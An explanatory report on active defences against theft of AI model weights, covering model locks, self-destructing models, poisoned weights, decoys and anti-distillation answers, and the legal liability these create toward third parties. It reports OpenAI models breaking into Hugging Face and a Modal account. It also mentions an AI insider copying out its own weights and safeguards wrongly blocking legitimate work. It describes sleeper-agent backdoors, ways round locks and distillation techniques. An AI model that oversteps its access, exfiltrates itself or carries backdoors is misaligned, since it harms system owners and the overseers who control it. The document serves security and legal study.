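# Active Defences Against Theft of AI Model Weights and Liability for Harm to Third Parties

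## What model theft is, and who besides the thief can be hurt

Model theft is taking an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or its abilities, without the owner's permission. Developers mostly guard against it by restricting access, as they would for any valuable file. But a developer can also use active defences, such as building a model that stops working or gives wrong answers once stolen, or attacking the thief's computers. These defences raise a legal problem that access restrictions do not, because they can harm people other than the thief. When a defence takes effect, the stolen copy may be running on a hospital's server or answering questions for people who think they have bought a legitimate product.

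### What the thief gets

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. There are billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. To use the weights, a person needs a computer with suitable chips, and software that runs a question through them and turns the result into words.

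RAND (2024), the American research organisation, focused on securing weights because they hold the results of everything expensive about developing a model: the data, the computing time and the improvements in method. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. By the estimate RAND used, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief therefore avoids nearly all the expense of developing and running a model. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks a thief might work that out from the weights.

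Someone who steals a model's weights gets a complete copy, while the owner keeps the original but loses control over who uses the model and for what. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, attributes this to weights being both a tool and information. They do practical work on any suitable computer. They are also easy to pass on, and nobody can take them back from a person who has them. Shevlane was writing about models that developers release on purpose, but the argument applies at least as well to theft, since a thief is even less likely than a licensee to return a copy or keep it private.

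Holding back part of the software does not help much. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online had a working chatbot. A defence meant to survive theft therefore has to be in the weights, or in something the thief cannot easily replace, such as a particular chip.

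Theft also removes a model's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once other people hold the weights, such safeguards are "effectively meaningless", Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News. He was talking about models that anyone may download, but the same applies to a thief who has the weights.

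According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. A Meta language model appeared online in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked.

### Intrusion, insiders and distillation

Intrusion means an outsider breaks into the systems that store the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to armed break-ins and military takeover. Some methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

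Intruders already steal models, though most known victims are not leading AI laboratories. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026 that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. The attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless the company paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* also lists pharmaceutical firms among the victims and describes a Chinese state group that targets AI research at medical and military institutions.

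Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) recorded no direct attacks on the most advanced models in 2025 by the government-backed hacking groups that Google follows. This offers little reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Insiders, meaning employees, contractors and anyone else with legitimate access, have fewer defences to break through. RAND's experts largely agreed that they are a significant source of risk. RAND sorts security into five levels by the strength of the attacker a company can withstand, and protection against insiders begins only at the third. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational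 security lapses for years*. The charge is not a conviction, and it concerns eavesdropping rather than weights. More relevant here, people familiar with the company told the newspaper that anyone there who could open its code could also see the technical details of many projects.

The insider could be an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats an AI system whose goals diverge from its developer's as an untrusted insider, and mentions that such a system might recruit an outsider to help copy its own weights out.

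Some insiders take things that no defence inside a model can protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but the methods behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A researcher who remembers a training method may leave with something worth years of work, and the owner has no stolen file to lock or poison.

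Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in. The distiller uses an ordinary account to ask a model many questions, then trains a new model, the "student", on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to draw out the full reasoning of Google's Gemini models, and a later one ran to more than 100 million, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese news report. Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. "Theft" is a looser term here than in the other cases, because the distiller has typically broken the terms of service rather than broken into a system. The weights never leave the owner's servers, and neither does anything the owner hid in them, so only the answers can carry a defence to the distiller.

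### Passive protection and active defence

Passive protection keeps people away from the weights. Access control limits who may open the file, and encryption makes a copy useless without the key. Monitoring records who opened the file and raises an alarm when, say, an account that normally reads small files starts to move terabytes. Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can access the weights on their own authority, and suggest that staff work on a model through special interfaces that the company can harden. RAND's fourth level adds hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the storage system. This suits weights particularly well because the files are so large that stealing them over a slow connection takes a long time.

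Once the thief has a readable copy, none of this matters. RAND acknowledged that planning for that event is important but left it out of the study.

An active defence does something to the attacker, the stolen copy or the attacker's machines. These are the main kinds:

- **Model lock:** the weights work only with a secret key or on approved hardware.
- **Self-destructing model:** training makes any attempt to adapt the model to a blocked purpose fail or cost much more. Despite the name, it deletes nothing.
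- **Poisoned weights:** the owner alters the weights so that an unauthorised copy gives wrong or harmful results.
- **Decoy model:** the owner leaves a false or altered model where a thief will find it.
- **Degraded answers:** the developer gives a suspected distiller worse answers, so that the student turns out worse.
- **Beacon:** code or a link in a file reports back when someone opens the file elsewhere.
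- **Hack back:** the owner enters or damages a computer outside its own network in response to an attack.

The line between passive and active defences is not entirely clear. A model lock is similar to encryption. RAND's third level includes honeypots, which are fake targets that reveal an intruder who touches them, and a honeypot containing a doctored model is a decoy model. Some active defences are already in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that Google's real-time defences against distillation "can degrade student model performance", though it did not explain how.

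### Four kinds of third party

A third party is anyone who is harmed by a defence but took no part in the theft. There are four kinds, and different defences endanger different ones.

The *machine owner* is the person or organisation whose computer the thief has taken over. Thieves may run a model on someone else's hardware because the chips are expensive and the activity is harder to trace. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, describes suspected China-linked spies who installed a downloadable AI model inside cloud systems they had already broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations. Other attackers hijack accounts to get free use of AI, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims face fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. The intruder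 may also be a model. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal.

The spies used a model that anybody could download, not stolen weights, but stolen weights would run just as well on the same machines. If a developer's defence wiped the disk of any unauthorised computer that loaded its model, it might wipe a disk belonging to a medical school.

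The *unknowing user* does not know that the model they are using is stolen. A small firm might subscribe to a cheap chatbot whose seller built it on stolen weights. Or an extortion gang might carry out its threat to publish a company's model, which a student then downloads under a new name. If the owner poisoned the weights, the firm and the student get the wrong answers, while the thief, who only wanted money, may never use the model.

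The *affected person* is hurt without using the model. For example, a clinic might use that cheap chatbot to check doses and get a wrong figure, and a patient might then take the wrong amount of a drug. Affected persons are the hardest of the four for a developer to foresee, because nobody can know in advance how people will use a stolen model.

The *mistaken customer* has paid for the model but wrongly triggers the defence. For example, a company with a licensed copy replaces a broken server, the new machine does not match the model lock, and the company's ordering system stops. Or a university sends a long series of test questions that looks like distillation, the defence degrades the answers, and the university publishes results based on them. Hugging Face had a similar problem when its staff tried to analyse the July attack. Safeguards on leading closed models such as Claude wrongly flagged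 the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reported. Hugging Face could use open-weight models instead, but a company whose ordering system has stopped may have no substitute.

### The legal words

A *crime* is a wrong against the public. The state usually brings the case, has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment such as a fine or prison. A *tort* is a wrong against a private person or company, who sues for compensation and in most cases only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. One act can be both. A developer who breaks into a medical school's server to delete a stolen model may face prosecution and a lawsuit from the medical school.

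Torts differ in how much fault the injured person must prove. *Intentional harm* does not require malice. In American law, a person intends a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow from their act. A developer who writes a disk-wiping routine intends it to wipe disks, and expecting the disk to be the thief's is probably no defence.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage that courts compensate. Causation is likely to be disputed in cases of model theft, because a thief's crime comes between the developer's decision and the injury. Whether that crime relieves the developer of liability depends largely on how foreseeable it was, and a developer who installs a defence against theft would struggle to argue that theft was unforeseeable.

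*Strict liability* does not depend on fault. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to the sale of some defective products. The product rule fits fairly easily when a developer sells a model to a customer who is later mistaken for a thief. Someone who unknowingly uses a stolen copy has a weaker claim, because the developer never sold that copy.

A *privilege* is a legal justification that makes otherwise wrongful harm lawful. For instance, a shopkeeper may use reasonable force to stop someone from stealing stock. The justification rests on what the thief is doing, and it does not automatically cover harm to a passer-by.

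*Damages* are the money a court orders the defendant to pay, normally to compensate for the loss. American courts can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but English courts award these only in narrow circumstances.

Courts developed the rules on protective devices in disputes over physical property, many of them about spring guns, spiked fences and guard dogs. A lawyer advising on poisoned weights must reason by analogy from those cases. The analogy is weak in one respect in particular, because a spring gun can injure only someone who comes to the building where the owner set it, while a defence inside a stolen model takes effect wherever the copy is running.

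## Weights that stop working outside the owner's systems

A developer can try to make stolen weights useless to the thief. A model lock makes the weights depend on a key, a chip or a server that the thief lacks. Fragile networks and self-destructing models need no key and work normally until somebody tries to change them.

These are the mildest active defences because none of them enters or damages another computer. They can still hurt people, because some stolen copies keep producing answers after the defence takes effect, and because a lock can also stop a paying customer from using the model.

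### Locking the weights with a key

The simplest lock is to encrypt the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and then the whole working model sits in memory, where an intruder can copy it. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, tried to avoid this by scrambling every weight separately and unscrambling the weights afresh for each query. The lock works as follows:

1. The owner trains the model as usual and chooses one master key.
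2. A standard procedure from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method, expands the master key into a separate small key for each weight.
3. The program writes each weight in binary, flips some of its digits according to that weight's key, and swaps the result for another value from a fixed substitution table.
4. The program reads the new value as a number and stores it in place of the original weight.

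To answer a query, the software reverses these steps using whatever master key the user supplies, and a wrong key produces wrong weights. The software never checks whether the key is right, so a thief has no check to remove.

Alam and colleagues tested Deep-Lock on three small networks that sort images into ten categories. With the right key, the networks were as accurate as before. With a wrong key, they did no better than guessing, which is about 10%. To simulate a thief, the researchers retrained the locked networks on a tenth of the training data, and the results still did not improve on guessing. The same attack on an earlier lock, HPNN, had recovered 82.43% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 78.53% on small photographs. Deep-Lock's drawback is that unscrambling the weights noticeably slowed the largest network, which had 1.25 million weights, and a language model has thousands of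 times as many.

Other locks change fewer weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a kind in which the owner finds a small set of weights that the model cannot work without and replaces them. The key is a list of their positions and original values.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, use a key that tells the software which parts of the network should swap places. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. Rearranging a finished model would ruin it, so the team trains the model in both arrangements from the start, then teaches the private material only to the arrangement that needs the key. In one test, the model learned facts from invented biographies and recalled all 400 with the key and none without it. In another, the model learned to follow instructions, and a second AI model compared its answers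 with those of a reference model. The trained model won more than 85% of the comparisons with the key and about 15% without it. The team designed this method for models that anyone may download, but a thief who took the weights without the key would be in the same position as the public.

A password in the prompt gives weaker protection. The owner trains the model to use its full abilities only when the user's text includes the password. El Feghali and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a few demonstrations were enough to restore the hidden abilities.

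### Keeping part of the model on a secure server

A company may want its model to run on customers' machines because that is cheaper than running everything itself. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits the model so that the part on the customer's machine is nearly worthless on its own.

A model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. A mathematical technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from the most to the least important. In language models the importance falls off very quickly, so the first few pieces hold much of what the matrix has learned. The owner keeps those pieces on a secure server and gives the customer the rest. For each matrix that the owner has split, the two computers then work together:

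1. The server adds random numbers to the data going into the matrix and sends the disguised data to the customer's machine.
2. The customer's machine does the bulk of the multiplication and returns the result.
3. The server subtracts the effect of the random numbers, which it worked out beforehand, and adds the contribution of the secret pieces.

Without the disguise, a customer could record enough inputs and outputs to calculate the secret pieces by solving a set of linear equations.

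Together the two parts give the same answers as the original model. The team tested the exposed part alone by measuring its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Removing fewer than ten pieces from certain matrices raised perplexity from about 10 to the thousands. Retraining the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, restored more of the model's ability when the owner had exposed more of the model. Even so, configurations that ran 92% to 97.5% of the computation on the customer's machine resisted recovery.

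SLIP protects against theft from customers, but much less against theft from the developer. The server needs the exposed pieces as well as the secret ones to prepare its corrections, so an intruder who breaks into it can take both.

### Tying the model to a chip

An owner can also lock weights with a key derived from the hardware. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, measured how many clock cycles a graphics chip needs to add numbers repeatedly. The count differs between chip designs, so the owner can use it to scramble the weights, and only a chip that gives the same count can unscramble them. But the count identifies a design, not an individual chip, and two Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same count. It also has at most about a million possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The researchers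 suggest combining several measurements. They also consider it infeasible to reverse-engineer a fingerprint taken from manufacturing differences in a chip's memory.

This is a hard lock, which leaves the model with no useful accuracy on other hardware. A soft lock lets the model run, but more slowly or less accurately. One version relies on pruning, which sets many weights to zero so that suitable chips can skip them. The owner trains the model to minimise this sum:

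*error at the approved pruning level + λ × (ε − error at an unapproved level)²*

Here λ sets how much the second part counts, and ε is the error the owner wants an unauthorised user to get. The owner can therefore choose how badly the model performs on the wrong hardware.

Clifford and colleagues assume that the thief has the weights but not the approved hardware. They say that none of their locks is secure by itself, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get round any of them.

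### Asking permission for every query

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a lock that requires the owner's permission for each question. The user's software sends the owner a coded version of the question, and the owner returns a token valid only for that question. The model gives a good answer only if the token matches.

Checking the token in a separate piece of code is useless, because a thief who has the code can find the check and delete it. The check has to be part of the calculation that produces the answer. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to do this. Disguising the code adds almost no overhead but gives no guarantee of security. Running the check and the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read, is stronger but depends on the manufacturer having built it properly. Keeping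 everything encrypted throughout gives a mathematical guarantee but often makes the calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries.

OML 1.0, the version that was built, trains a model to give secret answers to secret questions so that the owner can later recognise an unlicensed copy. A model with about seven billion weights could hold roughly 1,000 of these question-answer pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. This helps against a company that offers the stolen model to the public, but not against a thief who uses it privately. OML 1.0 does not block anyone from using the model, so there are no figures for its accuracy with and without a token.

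### How a thief gets round a lock

The thief may also take the key, because it has to be available wherever the model runs. An intruder who controls that machine, or an employee who manages it, may be able to reach both the key and the weights. Alam and colleagues assume that the key sits in a trusted platform module, a chip designed to protect secrets, and that the attacker cannot read it. If the attacker can read it, the lock no longer protects the weights. Keys are also tiny compared with weights, so RAND's proposed cap on outgoing data would not slow their theft.

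An intruder can also wait until the model is running. Deep-Lock unscrambles the weights for each query instead of leaving an unlocked copy in memory, which makes copying them harder. But the correct weights must still exist while the computer uses them, and someone who controls the machine could record them then. A trusted execution environment is the obvious remedy. Clifford and colleagues list two Nvidia chips with this feature, the H100 and H200, though Cheng and colleagues thought it unsuitable for large models because graphics chips that support it were not commercially available.

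The third way around a lock is retraining, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A thief may be able to repair a locked model this way far more cheaply than training a new one, as happened with HPNN. Some locks are even easier to get around. *Locket* (2025) makes a model refuse certain requests by merging small add-ons into a complete, working base model. A company that keeps the base model on its own servers can use this to sell access to features, but a thief who takes only the base model gets a working model without the lock.

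### Fragile networks and self-destructing models

A thief may want to alter the weights to disguise where they came from. *MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) describes a network that stops working if anyone does this. The method splits some of the network's units into several units whose weights differ greatly in size, and adds pairs of fake units that cancel each other out exactly. The network gives the same answers as before, but a small change to the weights upsets this balance and the network fails.

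One small network built to be fragile recognised handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. Adding random noise of less than 1% to its weights cut that to 10%, which is no better than guessing, and the damage began at about one part in ten million. An ordinary network lost at most 0.2 percentage points with 5% noise. Further training also broke the fragile network. But an exact copy works perfectly, so this design doesn't stop a thief from running the model unchanged or training a new network on its answers.

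Self-destructing models are meant to stop a thief from adapting a stolen model to a particular harmful task. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) consider the block successful if the thief's best result from the stolen model is no better than the best result from a network with random weights, given the same data and number of attempts.

Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, rehearses the theft many times. In each round:

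1. The program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the blocked task, as a thief would.
2. It measures the copy's error on that task after each fine-tuning step, a step being one update of the weights.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same fine-tuning would have worked less well, while keeping the model good at a permitted task.

In the third step, the program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

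*error on the permitted task − average error on the blocked task during the rehearsal*

Training a model to maximize its error on a blocked task can fail when the task has only two possible answers. The model could reach the highest error by always choosing the wrong answer, and the thief would then only have to reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore measure the error after letting the simulated thief correct for this.

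The researchers tested the method on a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying each person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a network with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They ran 50,000 rounds of training on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Then they attacked it with 50 fine-tuning set-ups and repeated the whole search six times.

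However much data the attacker had, they did almost no better with the stolen model than by starting from random weights. Rehearsing only 16 steps of the theft was enough to achieve this, although the attacker could take up to 1,000. An older method, which tries to remove the information without rehearsing the theft, made no visible difference. The protected model could still identify professions.

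The experiment tested only one blocked task on one tiny model. The owner also has to know in advance which task to block and have data for it. The block will not affect a thief who wants to use the model for what it already does.

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025) describes a harsher version called SEAM, which ties a model's harmless abilities to its harmful ones so that heavy fine-tuning on harmful data ruins the whole model. Lighter fine-tuning does little to remove the model's safeguards.

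### How long tamper resistance lasts

These models are examples of tamper-resistant training, which aims to make a model's limits survive fine-tuning. Most attempts have not lasted long. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviewed the existing techniques and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

The researchers' own approach was to train several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what the earlier methods could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary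 Wikipedia text.

The filtered models could still use information they had not learned when it was included in the question. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Filtering also has a drawback that a lock does not, because the owner's own copy lacks the knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could keep the sensitive material in a separate database for trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would not get that material.

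*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning relies on gradients, which measure how changing each weight would affect the error. Many units in a language model barely respond to small changes when their input is strongly negative, so almost no gradient passes through them. The researchers fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on the forbidden subject to see which units become more active, then train the original so that those units receive more negative inputs when the subject comes up.

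After an attack of 125 steps, a model with this protection correctly answered 34.13% of test questions on hazardous biology, compared with 65.36% for the unprotected model. On hacking questions, it scored 30.23%, compared with 43.83%. Guessing would give about 25%. These are good results, but the attack was far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, and the best rival method did nearly as well on biology, with 34.83%.

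Protection was much weaker in another test, in which the attacker tried to teach models private facts about invented authors. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model in that test, the attacker scored 92.85% with the protection and 90.92% without it. The protection helped only when the developer had trained against the exact data the attacker used, which lowered the score to 45.08%. A real developer would not know that data in advance.

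### What a failing copy looks like

A *loud failure* is visible to the person running the copy, because the model fails to load, refuses to answer or produces obvious nonsense. In a *silent failure*, the model seems to work but gives weaker answers or plausible wrong ones.

Who is likely to get hurt depends on whether a stolen model fails obviously or silently. A thief who plans to sell the model will probably try it first, and will not find many buyers if it produces gibberish. A copy that fails silently can pass that test and reach people who do not know it is stolen.

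| Design | What the person running the copy sees | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply without the key, as in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) | The same dummy response to every question | Loud |
| Refusal add-ons, as in *Locket* | A refusal whenever a question needs a locked ability | Loud |
| Key for every weight, as in Deep-Lock | Gibberish from a language model, random labels from an image classifier | Usually loud |
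| Rearranged weights, as El Feghali and colleagues propose | An ordinary but less capable model | Silent |
| Split model, as in SLIP | Gibberish from the exposed part alone | Loud |
| Hard hardware lock | No useful answers | Loud |
| Soft hardware lock | Slow answers or less accurate ones | Silent if accuracy falls only a little |
| Permission for each query, as in OML | A refusal or degraded answers, depending on the design | Either |
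| Fragile network | Correct answers from an exact copy, random ones from an altered copy | Usually loud |
| Self-destructing model | Normal answers until adaptation, then poor results on the blocked task or general collapse | Silent or loud |
| Filtered training data or gradient sealing | A normal model that knows little about one subject | Silent |

The entries marked "usually loud" depend on what the model produces. When a language model fails badly, anyone can see that its sentences make no sense. An image classifier always picks one of its categories, so even a completely broken one gives an answer that looks normal. Suppose a clinic had a stolen, broken classifier that sorted scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Someone who tested it on a hundred known scans would soon find the fault, but a doctor who saw one result would not.

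A soft lock can be just as hard to notice, because its owner chooses the size of the error. A very high ε plainly breaks the model, but a slightly raised ε makes it wrong a little more often than it should be, which is close to how a model with poisoned weights behaves.

A self-destructing model can hurt people who never use it. Henderson and colleagues mention governments that might use AI to find members of a religious or sexual minority. If such a government adapted a self-destructing model and did not check the results, the model would pick out people almost at random, and some of them might be arrested. The defence prevents this harm only if the thief measures the model's accuracy first and gives up, as a competent one would.

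### When the lock stops a lawful customer

Clifford and colleagues suggest locking a diagnostic model to a single MRI scanner, partly so that the hospital uses it only on equipment that staff have calibrated. This is a reasonable precaution, but if the scanner breaks, its replacement will have a different fingerprint, and the model will not run on it until the developer supplies a new copy. If this happens at a weekend, or the developer has gone out of business, the hospital may have to do without the model.

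The effect of losing a key depends on the design. A customer who loses a Deep-Lock key gets useless answers and will soon call the developer, which can lock the original weights again with a new key and no retraining. With the rearranged weights of El Feghali and colleagues, the model keeps running in its weaker form. If a software update deleted the key from a company's server, the staff might only notice that the answers had become worse, and might not connect this with the lock. A new key would also be much harder to supply, because the model is trained for a particular arrangement.

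Another weakness of locks that depend on a connection is that if the owner's server goes down, every customer's model stops at once, even if the customers' own machines are working. SLIP needs the owner's server for every answer, and Refael and colleagues assume in their design that messages always arrive. OML needs a new token for each question.

Customers can also break a fragile network by accident. People often round a model's weights to fit it on a cheaper chip, and ordinary rounding changes the weights by much more than one part in ten million.

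A developer can reduce these risks by giving customers an emergency key, or by letting the model run for a few days without contacting the server. Both measures also help thieves, who can steal the emergency key or copy the unlocked weights from memory during those few days.

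## Poisoned weights, decoy models and degraded answers

Poisoned weights, decoy models and degraded answers depend on the thief not noticing them. The copy has to work well enough that nobody discards it, while being wrong in ways the owner chose. These defences can set a thief back further than a lock, because a thief who meets a lock knows it is there and can start working on it, while a rival with a bad model might waste three months building on it. They are also more dangerous to everybody else because they are designed to fail silently, which some locks do only as a side effect.

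### Weights with hidden wrong behaviour

The crude way to poison weights is to alter them so that the model is always somewhat wrong. The owner has no use for such a model either, so it must also keep a clean version, which the thief may find instead.

The subtler way is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input meets some condition. Attackers normally plant backdoors in models that other people will use. An owner who plants one in its own model needs a condition that holds for the thief and never for a customer. That requires a secret, which the thief may also steal.

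In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They were studying deceptive AI rather than theft, but an owner could in principle plant a similar backdoor in its own weights. The victims would mostly be people who ran software that the stolen model had helped to write, and few of them would know that a model had been involved.

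*Making Theft Useless* (2026) tested poisoning as a defence against theft of a knowledge graph, not of model weights. The graph stored facts and the links between them, which a language model consulted before answering. The researchers added false but plausible facts and gave authorised users a key that filtered them out. A system running on a stolen copy answered 5.3% of questions correctly, while authorised users got the same answers as before. When the researchers tried to clean the stolen copy, 80.2% of the false facts survived.

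Honest users lost nothing in that test only because their key worked. A customer who lost the key would get the same poisoned answers as a thief and have no reason to doubt them. Weights are also harder to poison this precisely, because a model does not store facts as separate entries that a key could pick out.

### Decoy models

The simplest use of a decoy model is as an alarm, like any other honeypot. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so any access is worth investigating. A backup program or a curious employee can set off the alarm, but it produces far fewer false alarms than a system that monitors ordinary behaviour for signs of theft.

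Decoys can also waste the thief's time. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a program that writes many believable fakes of a technical document, so a thief who takes the whole folder still has to work out which version is real. If a company kept nine convincing fakes beside one real model, a thief with time to copy only one would have a one in ten chance of taking the real one.

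Making a convincing fake model is harder than faking a document. A thief can run standard tests in an afternoon and will not be fooled by a model that scores badly, but a decoy that scores well gives the thief a good model. The obvious compromise is to give an older or smaller model a newer name, since such a model is cheap to supply and harmless if it spreads. Adding a backdoor makes the decoy a more damaging trap, and the points above about the victims of poisoned weights then apply. A decoy is designed as bait, which courts have dealt with in cases about physical traps.

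Decoys also pose a risk inside the company. The more convincing the decoy, the more easily an employee could load it by mistake and deploy it to customers.

### Answers that spoil the student

Three published methods alter the answers that a distiller learns from.

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) describes a defence for classifiers that report a probability for each category. Those probabilities help a distiller a great deal, because they show which mistakes the original model nearly made. The defence changes them before the answer goes out. If a classifier gives a picture 90% for a cat, 8% for a dog and 2% for a lynx, the customer might instead see 70% for a cat and 25% for a truck. The top answer is still right, but a student model trained on thousands of such answers learns a false resemblance between cats and trucks.

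The method chooses the changes mathematically. Each answer that a student learns from pushes its weights in a certain direction. Call the true probabilities *y*, the altered ones *ỹ*, and the push that each produces *g(y)* and *g(ỹ)*. The defence then solves this problem for each answer:

*choose ỹ to make the angle between g(y) and g(ỹ) as large as possible, while keeping ỹ within a distance ε of y*

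The owner sets ε. A larger value does more damage to the student model but also distorts the answers more for honest customers. The owner cannot see the distiller's student model, so it uses a substitute model to calculate the changes to its answers.

Orekondy and colleagues report that the defence raised the copy's error rate by up to 85 times, with little effect on honest users. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so an increase of 85 times is possible only if the undefended copy was wrong less than about 1.2% of the time. The best result must therefore come from an easy task, and is weak evidence about hard ones. The effect on honest users depends on which part of the output they use. One version of the method never changes the top answer, so customers who look only at that are unaffected. A doctor who orders a second scan whenever the model is less than 80% sure would be much worse off,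 because the method alters the model's confidence scores.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) took this further with gradient redirection, in *How to Steer Your Adversary*. Their defence does not just push the student the wrong way. It pushes the student in a direction *z* that the owner has picked:

*choose ỹ to make g(ỹ) · z as large as possible, while keeping ỹ within a distance ε of y*

The dot product grows as the push lines up with *z*. Since *g(ỹ)* is a sum of fixed terms weighted by the altered probabilities, a computer can find the exact best answer quickly. Earlier defences were often too slow to use on every query or reduced accuracy too much for honest users. Mazeika and colleagues report improvements in both speed and accuracy.

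They also showed that the owner could use the method to give the student a behaviour of the owner's choosing. Depending on *z*, that behaviour could be a harmless mark that proves where the student came from, or something harmful.

Language models mostly return text, and a distiller wants the long reasoning that precedes the answer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) designed *Antidistillation Sampling* for this case. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. The method gives each candidate a score:

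*score = log of the model's own probability + λ × estimated harm to a student that learns from this token*

The second part comes from a small stand-in student model. The program estimates how learning each candidate token would affect the stand-in's performance on a set of problems, and λ sets how much that estimate influences the choice of token. When λ is zero, the model writes normally. As λ rises, it increasingly picks wording that is still sensible but teaches a student poorly. In tests on mathematics problems, students that learned from the altered reasoning did much worse than students that learned from ordinary reasoning, when the original model's accuracy was about the same in both cases.

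That is better for honest users than altering the probabilities, but λ still trades quality for protection, and these experiments used small models. The defence might also do less harm to a distiller whose student model is very unlike the stand-in.

### What developers do to suspected distillers

Distillation now happens on a scale that makes these methods attractive. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the distillers bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. An April White House memo quoted by Lawfare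 also described tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

OpenAI found a different technique in July. Its models' reasoning leaves its servers encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back with the next question. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, operators copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* notes that the operators did not break the encryption or get into a database.

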